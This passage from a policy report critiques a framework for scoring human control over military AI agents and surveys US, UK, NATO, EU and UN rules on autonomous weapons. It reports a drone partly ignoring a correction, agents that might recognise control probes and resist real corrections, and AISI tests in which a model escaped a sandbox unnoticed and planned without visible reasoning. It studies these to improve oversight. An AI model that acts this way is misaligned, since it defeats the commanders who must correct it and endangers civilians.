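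2. Correction absorption occurs when an agent acknowledges a correction but replans so that little changes. The correction impact ratio, *CIR*, is the actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change, and *n*₂ = min(*CIR* / *CIR*target, 1). Before deployment, an agent must achieve a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones.

3. Belief resistance occurs when an agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's authority. The epistemic divergence index, *EDI*, is the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any key assessment. The metric is *n*₃ = max(1 − *EDI* / *EDI*max, 0).

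4. Commitment irreversibility occurs when small permitted actions add up to something that nobody can undo. Each action has a score from 0, for reading a database, to 1, for sending an authorisation to release a weapon. The commander sets an irreversibility budget, *I*B, and software keeps a running total of the scores, *I*C. The metric is *n*₄ = max(1 − *I*C / *I*B, 0). When the total reaches the budget, the agent must stop and ask for new authorisation.

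5. State divergence occurs when the operator's picture of the agent goes out of date. If *SF* is the time since the last successful check-in, *n*₅ = max(1 − *SF* / *SF*max, 0). After a missed check-in, the agent may take only reversible actions.

6. Cascade severance occurs when one compromised agent's odd behaviour makes others defensive, so that they resist correction and look odd in turn. The metric *n*₆ is the share of agents that respond correctly to small test orders and are behaving in line with their last confirmed instructions.

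The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

*CQS* = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆).

It determines how much freedom the agents have.

| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Check-ins and test orders become more frequent |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Agents take only reversible actions, and their irreversibility budgets are frozen |
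| 0.2 to below 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Agents hold position and protect themselves; anything else needs explicit authorisation |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Agents follow a preset routine, such as returning to base |

Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions, so the agent can't reason its way around them. The test orders, which Sahoo calls control probes, are small and harmless, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly. If an agent keeps relying on a doubtful belief, the operator can order a "belief reset", which returns the agent's confidence to a neutral starting point and rebuilds it from approved sources. Any score below 0.6 leads to a formal review. Sahoo divides the work among developers, procurement agencies, commanders, national regulators and international bodies, so each safety property has someone responsible for it.

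### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. Each has an irreversibility budget of 5, the group has a collective budget of 25, and the drones check in every 15 minutes.

| Minute | Event | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₃ | *n*₄ | *n*₅ | *n*₆ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
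| 23 | An enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three drones accept it | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 28 | The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target, and one only partly complies | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 45 | A scheduled check-in succeeds | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 |

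The drones go from normal operations to elevated monitoring, spend about five minutes under restricted autonomy, and return to normal after the last check-in. Using the lowest of the six metrics instead of their average helps at minute 28, when the average of 0.78 would have let the drones take irreversible actions while one of them was resisting an order.

The first four scores are correct, since each is the lowest number in its row, but the last one can't be right as the scenario stands. The irreversibility metric was 0.71 at minute 33, so 1.45 of the 5 points had been used. A running total of scores that are never negative can't fall, so *n*₄ can't rise without a new budget. The overall score can therefore be no higher than 0.71 at minute 45, and the drones should still be under elevated monitoring. To support a score of 0.86, the commander would have to raise the budget to about 10.4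 or cancel some of the points already used. Sahoo allows commanders to replenish budgets elsewhere, but no one does so in the scenario.

The budget also has a design flaw. Once an agent has spent more than 40 per cent of it, *n*₄ drops below 0.6, which triggers restricted autonomy and freezes the rest. With a budget of 5, an agent that has spent exactly 2 points and then takes an action with the maximum score of 1 is frozen at 3, so it never reaches the point at which it is supposed to stop and ask for new authorisation. A commander who wants to allow 5 points of irreversible action would need to set the budget at 12.5. The dashboard alert for this metric, set at 0.3, also comes too late, because the agent would already be at minimal autonomy.

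The correction metric seems to use two different target values. At minute 0, a ratio of 0.92 gives a metric of 0.92, so the target value must be 1. At minute 28, the noncompliant drone moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the false target, and its ratio of 0.4 gives a metric of 0.67, which requires a target value of 0.6. This is the certification threshold for moderate corrections, so the value may depend on the size of the correction, but it is back at 1 by minute 33. A fixed value of 1 would make the score at minute 28 0.40, on the edge of minimal autonomy, while a fixed value of 0.6 would make the opening score 0.95. Neither would change the response levels, but a slightly worse reading at minute 28 would have grounded the mission if the value were 1 and made no difference if it were 0.6.

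Swarm coherence stays at 1.00 at minute 28 even though one of the eight drones is not following its latest order. If that drone counts as incoherent, the value should be 7/8 (about 0.88), but the overall score would be the same.

The belief metric alone produced the score of 0.58, which would have been the same if the drone had held the same beliefs but obeyed completely. The score therefore doesn't capture the combined effect of belief resistance and the absorbed correction, as Sahoo also writes that it does. Taking the lowest metric prevents one bad reading from being averaged away, but the result doesn't show whether there was one problem or several.

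Even a routine mission might trigger alerts. At minute 23, eight minutes after the scheduled check-in, *n*₅ is 0.85, which implies an *SF*max of about 53 minutes. With that setting, the metric would fall to 0.72 just before each check-in. The drones would spend roughly the last four minutes of every 15-minute interval under elevated monitoring, even though nothing was wrong.

These mistakes are easy to correct and do not undermine the idea of measuring control. But even a simple simulation would probably have exposed them, and Sahoo reports no trial of the formulas.

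### Problems with the metrics

Nobody has tested the thresholds, and Sahoo acknowledges that the metrics need calibration. Taking the lowest of six noisy readings also increases false alarms. If each metric wrongly falls below 0.6 in 2 per cent of readings, and the errors are independent, at least one of the six will do so about 11 per cent of the time. With a reading every minute, the drones would be restricted unnecessarily about seven times an hour, and commanders would soon want to switch the system off.

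The belief metric is the hardest to defend because it measures disagreement between the drone and its operator, not error. Suppose a drone is 95 per cent sure that a vehicle is an ambulance, which it is, while the operator, relying on older information, puts the chance at 20 per cent. The gap is 0.75 and the scenario's maximum gap is 1, so the metric falls to 0.25 and the drone drops to minimal autonomy. A belief reset could then replace the drone's correct identification with a belief based on the older information. If the drone and the operator both wrongly put the chance at 20 per cent, the metric would be a perfect 1.

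The operator in the scenario is right, so the scenario doesn't reveal this weakness. Sahoo requires the agent to show its conflicting evidence, which would help an operator who had time to read it. But he also requires the agent to defer to an explicit override unless that would break a built-in safety rule. A better design would treat a large disagreement as a reason to seek independent evidence, such as a second drone's view of the vehicle, before either the agent or the operator gives way.

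Measuring intent during a mission is even harder, because the interpretation metric comes from a test in which operators have written down the exact meaning of each order, and nobody does that in battle. If operators could write definitions that software could compare with the agent's plan, they would have little need to give the orders in ordinary language. In the scenario, the metric falls from 0.95 to 0.91 during the mission, but Sahoo gives no method for updating it.

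An agent's written reasoning gives one indirect view of its intentions, but it is becoming less informative. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down their working. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about six. This ability also lets a model plan more without leaving a record.

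Monitoring actions alone has limits too. In another AISI experiment, covered in the same report, a monitor had access to models' actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped the weakest simulated sandbox (an isolated test environment) without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

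Agents may recognise control probes, just as they may recognise tests before use. Sahoo insists that agents must be unable to distinguish probes from routine orders, because otherwise an agent could obey the probes and resist real corrections. This requirement was already hard to meet, and it gets harder as models become better at recognising tests. For example, an agent may easily spot a probe that orders it to turn a secondary sensor for no apparent reason. Probes would be more convincing if commanders used minor corrections that the mission actually needed.

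An enemy could also attack the score itself, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". It could feed in odd data or fake evidence that a sensor is compromised, pushing the score down and making a force restrict its own drones. Sahoo suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them randomly within approved limits. This would make the attack harder to plan, but it would also make the agents' behaviour harder for their own commander to predict.

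The score also adds work for people. An operator who had to state a confidence level for ten assessments on each of eight drones every 15 minutes would give more than five a minute. Sahoo recognises this and suggests that AI could handle routine monitoring, but commanders would then need a way to check the AI that calculates the score.

Some parts of the framework are much more practical than others. A clock can measure the time since the last check-in, and a counter can add up irreversible actions once someone has scored them. Software outside the agent can readily enforce limits on both. Interpretation and belief depend on judgements that nobody yet knows how to measure reliably in battle. A force could therefore adopt the check-in timer and a corrected irreversibility budget now, without combining them with weaker metrics in a single score.

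### What a trial would have to show

A useful trial would first check whether the score predicts loss of control. Researchers could run hundreds of simulated missions, secretly introduce failures into some of them and record whether the score fell early enough for someone to act. Independent judges who could not see the score would decide when control had been lost. Suppose control was lost in 50 of 1,000 missions, and a falling score gave warning in 45 of them but also led to restrictions on the agents in 10 per cent of the other 950. Commanders would then face 95 false alarms and 45 real ones, which might be acceptable for surveillance drones but not for a battery defending a base.

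The trial would also need a fair comparison. One group of operators could use the full score, and another could have the same outside limits, a check-in timer and a stop button. If both groups prevented the same number of harmful actions, the score would add complexity without improving safety. The operators should be serving personnel with a normal workload, because a developer watching one screen is likely to notice much more than an officer with other duties.

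Test missions should include cases in which the agent is right and the operator is wrong, and an opposing team should try to trigger needless restrictions. Researchers would have to set the thresholds before the main trial and then repeat the trial with a newer model. If the thresholds worked for only one version, the force would have to recalibrate the score whenever the supplier replaced the model.

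## Rules in the United States

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers only weapons. An agent that recommends targets but controls no weapon falls under a looser collection of principles, strategies and presidential orders, much of which the government rewrote in 2026.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

The directive would apply if a company offered the Army a drone that searches an area for missile launchers and attacks any it finds, because the drone is a weapon that selects its own targets. It would not apply to a mine, an unguided bomb or a missile that an operator steers all the way to the target.

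The Army would next check whether the drone needs a senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones are also exempt. The last exemption covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a beam that stalls an engine. Programmes must record why an exemption applies, both before development and before fielding. The launcher-hunting drone fits none of these exemptions, so it needs two approvals.

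Before the weapon enters formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.

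Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the officials look for results instead of plans. Tests must have shown that operators can exercise judgment with the real controls and training, and that engineers can reprogram the drone fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must have finished their review, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in data or surroundings that could cause a failure.

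Formal development starts fairly late, usually after a preliminary design review, so much early research does not need the first approval. Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not cover science and technology work. The second approval, for fielding, is harder to avoid because "fielding" means any operational use, however the department bought the weapon. Calling a drone a prototype would not exempt it once a unit took it into combat.

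In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of a waiver within 30 days, explain its reasons, describe the weapon and say how long it expects the waiver to last.

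The duty to test applies even to weapons that have a waiver or are exempt from senior review. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After the first operational tests, they must also check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission.

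An approved weapon needs a new senior review only if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. An update that helped the drone recognise launchers under camouflage netting would probably need only tests, but adding fuel trucks to its targets would probably require both approvals again.

### What the directive does not require

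The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase did not appear in the policy, and the new text does not use it either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

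US rules allow a military service to field a weapon that selects targets without a person in the loop, if senior officials approve it. The belief that a person is always required probably comes from the rules for semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator must select. A service can avoid the senior review by keeping a person in the loop.

According to Lawfare, some leaders inside the department made the opposite mistake of treating the review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), Horowitz told reporters that year that the revision was meant to create a common understanding of the text inside and outside the Pentagon. He described the changes as fairly minor.

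It is hard to judge how strict the reviews are in practice, because outsiders can't tell how often officials approve a weapon, reject one or waive the review. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) would not comment on the process for any particular weapon. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. Congress requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of such weapons through 2029, but the report goes to the defence committees.

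### Principles and strategies for other AI

In February 2020, the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for all its AI. Staff must use AI with appropriate judgment and remain responsible for it. The department must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The relevant people must understand a system's data sources and methods. Each system must have well-defined uses and be tested for them throughout its life. People must be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

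If the brigade in the overnight example had followed these principles closely, somebody would have understood how the agent used the shelter database and might have learned that it gave up after several time-outs. But the principles neither name an official who must approve the agent nor set a test that it must pass.

The department's 2022 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway was meant to turn the principles into work that offices could carry out. It has 64 lines of effort in areas such as governance, buying and training. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

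The department's AI strategy of January 2026 changed the emphasis of "responsible AI" by calling for models free of supplier policies that could limit lawful military uses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that suppliers would have to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints.

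The old and new versions can coexist, because a force can reject its suppliers' limits and still impose strict limits of its own. But "lawful" is a low standard for deciding whether to rely on an agent. Using an agent could be lawful even if nobody has tested how it behaves when a database is missing, but a careful commander would still refuse to use it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The conflict over suppliers' limits became public in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its contract terms on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

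Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that AI allows surveillance on a scale that existing laws were not written for. The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, decides how the armed forces operate within the law. It was also concerned that a commander who depends on a model could lose access to it during an operation because the company objects to the mission.

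The Pentagon has a strong case that the government, rather than its suppliers, should set the limits on military AI. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and if every supplier set its own limits, a commander's options would depend on whose model was installed. The Pentagon's case is weaker if it treats existing policy as a substitute for Anthropic's terms. The directive permits fully autonomous weapons after senior approval, and the department can waive that approval or rewrite the directive. A contract clause ruling out such weapons would have added a limit, although the department could avoid it by changing supplier, as it did for Maven.

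Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures that month. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order that labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Both rulings were interim. By September, officials were preparing to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October.

### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) connects the memorandum to the dispute.

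This rule would stop a supplier from switching off a model during an operation. It could also help testers, because a supplier could not quietly replace the version they had approved. But the rule would also delay fixes. If a company discovered that its agent was skipping a database, it would have to tell the government and wait for approval before changing the agent, while units might still be using it.

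The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, reads the termination rule as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The White House text is less explicit. A filter that lets a supplier block certain requests would probably violate it, but a written promise by the government not to use a model in certain ways might not.

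The memorandum ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but the Pentagon had not published one by early December. It must inform the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but it doesn't have to inform the public.

Nobody outside the government can say what an update will change. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, which could justify either tighter or looser reviews. Its broader instruction to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment suggests looser ones. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach.

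Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, a week after the memorandum. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians, and that an enemy might provoke such incidents so that allies would deny US forces access to their bases. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support software, a question that goes beyond the 2023 text.

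Two less noticed orders in the memorandum matter more for agents. One required a policy on governing AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. The other gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which the White House would review before any publication. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance, which had banned some uses of AI and required extra checks for others, whether or not a weapon was involved. Until agencies have a replacement in force, fewer detailed rules will cover software that recommends targets.

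### Bills in Congress

Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill on 8 June that would put much of the directive into law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would make it department policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, with continuous human oversight. It would prohibit using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, for warrantless surveillance of people in the United States unless other law allows it, or for lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

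The bill would extend the two-stage review of weapons to "artificial intelligence capabilities" and reduce the number of reviewers. The under secretary for research and engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is responsible for advancing new technology. Under the bill, the under secretary would be the only official to verify each system before development, and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before deciding whether it was ready to be fielded.

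Each verification would last three years and would also cover "substantially similar" variants. Language models can change a lot in three years, and it may not be obvious when two versions are similar. For example, successive versions of Claude behaved very differently in Anthropic's replication of a hacking incident. The bill would require further tests after changes, which would reduce this problem if testers have enough staff.

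It is unclear whether the bill would cover an agent that recommends targets. Its exceptions include "systems that are not weapon systems", a phrase copied almost word for word from the directive. If that phrase exempted all software other than weapons, the provisions on AI capabilities would cover almost nothing, so a court might interpret it more narrowly. But because the exception applies to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, a literal reading could exempt an agent that searches for targets unprompted while leaving a simple classifier under review.

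Even if the bill covered the agent, some of the checks would suit it poorly. Reviewers would have to verify that it completes "engagements" within a set time and area, although it does not fire weapons. The bill also sorts AI capabilities into two risk levels. An agent would be in the higher level if it used certain private data or if its failure would severely damage the department's ability to carry out the agent's mission. That definition does not mention civilian deaths, whereas the equivalent definition for weapons covers risks to human life.

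The bill has an unusual exception for weapons that nobody monitors continuously. The secretary of defense could exempt one after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless a defense committee objected within 30 days. A single committee's power to block the exemption may be legally vulnerable because the Supreme Court struck down a similar congressional veto in 1983.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the Coons–Reed text in its draft defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators of the systems it covers be able to supervise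 a system, intervene and take manual control if it fails. The department would also have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets, and run a repository of failures and near misses.

The record-keeping rule would address a problem in the overnight example, where investigators had no log of the failed queries. The repository could help other units learn about the time-outs before they caused a strike on a shelter. The Pentagon's operational testing office would do much of the checking, although the department had asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

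The Senate draft had not become law by late October, when *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported that Congress was still considering safeguards. The 2026 act requires notice of waivers and more information about legal reviews but does not impose the draft's controls.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

While Congress debated safeguards, the Pentagon began planning the Autonomous Warfare Command, an organisation to buy and use autonomous systems faster. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would create its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

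The command is not yet operational, and a team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that calls for talks with Congress on the command's powers by the end of December, a nominee for commander by 7 January and initial operations by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if legislation doesn't arrive.

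The approved mission is to bring the forces and industry together to quickly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations", with engineers and troops changing equipment together in short cycles. This could correct the habit of showing operators a system only when it is too late to change it. It also puts pressure on the review process. If a unit changed a drone's targeting software every two weeks, somebody would have to decide 26 times a year whether the new version still fell within the old approval.

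The 2023 directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing weapons and submitting them for review. Combatant commanders are mainly responsible for using weapons only as approved. The new command would do both jobs, so an updated directive should state who checks the weapons the command develops for itself.

### Which rules reach a targeting agent

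The table shows how these rules apply to an agent that searches intelligence, ranks targets and sends them to an officer, but does not control a weapon.

| Rule | Does it reach the agent? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, unless the agent is part of a weapon system | Testing and clear controls, if it applies |
| 2020 ethical principles | Yes | Understanding of its data and methods, testing, and a way to switch it off |
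| January 2026 AI strategy | Yes, through the supplier's contract | The supplier's acceptance of any lawful use |
| Memorandum 11 | Yes | A reliable and controllable design, with no way for the supplier to disable it unilaterally |
| Coons–Reed bill, not law | Unclear | Review before development and before fielding |
| Senate committee's draft, not law | Unclear, since it largely follows Coons–Reed | Records of how the system selected targets, and reports of failures |
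| Law of armed conflict | Only through the people who use it | Feasible precautions, including checking targets |

Memorandum 11 probably comes closest to a general rule for such agents. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. An agent that skips a database without reporting it would be hard to reconcile with that definition. But the memorandum leaves the details to later policies and creates no rights that outsiders could enforce in court.

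Which rules apply may depend on what the department counts as one system. If an agent sends coordinates straight to a loitering munition, which then attacks, the two together select and engage a target without an operator, so they ought to count as one autonomous weapon and go through senior review. If an officer has to approve each target first, the department can classify the munition as semi-autonomous and the agent as separate software. The munition still needs testing under the directive, but neither part needs senior review, even if the officer approves 43 targets in 20 minutes.

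## Rules in other countries, in alliances and at the United Nations

Britain's Ministry of Defence applies one policy to all its AI, including an agent that ranks targets but never controls a weapon. The main American directive does not cover such an agent. Other governments have published less, and much of it consists of principles. The United Nations talks, the main attempt at a worldwide rule, concern autonomous weapons and had produced nothing binding by the end of November 2026.

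### The United Kingdom

The British policy is Joint Service Publication 936. Its first part, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is a directive to the whole department. According to *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the directive covers digital systems as well as robotic and autonomous ones. This scope is broad enough to include AI agents, although the policy doesn't name them. The policy also doesn't depend on a definition of an autonomous weapon, which matters because the government told a House of Lords committee in 2024 that it would not adopt one.

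Under the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, AI must comply with the law and with five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Projects with greater ethical risk need approval from more senior people. The UK Defence Journal, citing the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), reports that each major organisation in the ministry has also appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance.

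Project teams have to produce evidence throughout a system's life. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published a handbook on how to do this. According to Burges Salmon, the handbook treats risks and duties as changing over time and needing continuous management. This approach suits agents well because a supplier may replace the language model after approval. The old evidence then no longer describes the system, and the team has to work out what to retest.

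The AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion aid made with the ministry's scientists, notes that the public has no access to the second part of JSP 936, the toolkit for assessing ethical risk. Outsiders therefore can't check how strictly the ministry grades risk, or whether an agent that ranks targets would count as a grave risk or a routine planning aid.

Suppose a British brigade wanted to use the agent that revised a target list overnight. The policy would require its project team to assess the risks, state who is responsible and show that the agent is reliable, which would give the team a reason to test it with the shelter database missing. The policy is less help when the agent misclassifies the warehouse at 03:10. The Responsible AI Senior Officer oversees compliance for a whole organisation and would not be monitoring the agent at that moment. Whoever is on duty would have to stop it under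 ordinary command authority, so the brigade's orders should specify who that is and how to stop the agent.

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but accepts that people may provide this involvement by setting a weapon's limits in advance. It gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, when the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person can react. This position is close to the American standard.

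Britain's Joint Concept Note 1/18, a 2018 paper on human–machine teaming, argued that advantage would go to forces that combine people, AI and robots well. A concept note explores ideas and gives no orders, and this one predates agents built on language models. A headquarters would have to look elsewhere for practical guidance, such as how many proposals one officer may review in an hour.

The British approach has a better scope than the American one but weaker outside checks. JSP 936 is departmental policy, which the Ministry of Defence can rewrite without asking Parliament. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive too, but Congress has at least made it report waivers and changes.

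### NATO

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, which matters most for agents, calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to AI in general, so they cover even an agent that only produces a list.

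NATO has few ways to enforce its AI principles. Members set up a Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to advise on the principles and work on a certification standard, but the alliance can't punish a member that ignores the principles. NATO has more control over what it buys for itself. In 2025 it acquired a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations, and it can write any condition it likes into such a contract.

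Coalitions create a further problem because a target list can pass between armies with different rules. Suppose an American agent that no senior official has reviewed proposes a target, and a British aircraft is the nearest one able to strike it. JSP 936 governs British AI, but here the AI is American and only the aircraft is British. Coalitions have long had a partial remedy, the "red card", which lets a national representative bar that country's forces from striking a particular target. But the agent will go on sending proposals to the other countries' forces, and the representative sees only the targets the agent has put on the list.

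### France, Australia, India and China

In 2021 the French armed forces ministry's ethics committee, which only advises, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would act outside any human command. It accepted "partially autonomous" ones on conditions that keep commanders in control of the mission. France and Germany have promoted a similar distinction at the UN. The distinction is clear at the extremes, but few armies want a weapon that nobody commands, so ruling such weapons out restricts them little. An agent that ranks targets for an officer falls well within what France permits.

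Australia told the UN expert group in 2019 that it relies on a "system of control", a series of checks that runs from legal review and design through training and rules of engagement to assessment after a mission. This avoids relying on a single approval, which is sensible for software that does its work long before anyone fires. But a long chain of checks can lead each official to assume that another one caught the problem. The most specific Australian text on agents is the advisory cyber guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its allies.

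In October 2024, India's armed forces launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy AI, developed by the country's defence research organisation. It has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It is meant for evaluating systems, which makes it closer in aim to a test standard than NATO's list is. Public accounts contain little about what score a system must reach or who may refuse one that falls short, and whether such a framework changes what a force buys depends on those details.

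China has set out its position mainly through diplomacy. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five characteristics: they are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout the task, nobody can terminate them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, as the paper implies, almost any off switch would make it acceptable. The Harpy would also fall outside the definition because it homes in on radars and does not learn, even though it needs no human intervention after launch.

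Chinese military writers describe a coming "intelligentised" form of war, in which AI speeds up every stage of command. Some expect people to move from approving each action to supervising many. These articles are debate among officers and scholars, not orders. China has published no internal policy comparable to JSP 936 or the Pentagon's directive, so outsiders cannot tell whether its forces have one or how strict it is.

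### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that organisations place on the market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exemption covers only these exclusive purposes, a company that sells the same language model to hospitals and to an army must still meet the Act's requirements for the civilian product, and the army may benefit from the documentation. The Act does not impose these requirements on the army's own agent, including its databases and permissions.

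The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also leaves out national defence. That leaves European forces subject to national policy, the law of armed conflict and one narrow EU rule on funding. The 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage people. It is unusual for a binding rule to use the campaigners' phrase. But a member state can still pay for such a weapon itself, and the fund can support a munition that seeks out radars or an AI agent that proposes targets.

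### The text the UN experts agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The treaty has 128 parties, any of which can block a decision. Its expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of an agreement, without settling whether it would be legally binding.

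The group's report of 4 September 2026 counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system any mix of weapons and technical components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, and so kill people, without an operator stepping in. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari illustrates the difference in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, so under the older wording the station was not part of the weapon. Under the new wording, it is less clear whether the station is part of the weapon, although the chair told delegates that the meaning had not changed.

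The question matters for targeting agents. In a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, the part that finds the target may differ from one strike to the next. Sari points out that software merely capable of feeding data into such a network might count as part of the weapon, and that states might then have to review it under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. He doubts this was clearly the intention.

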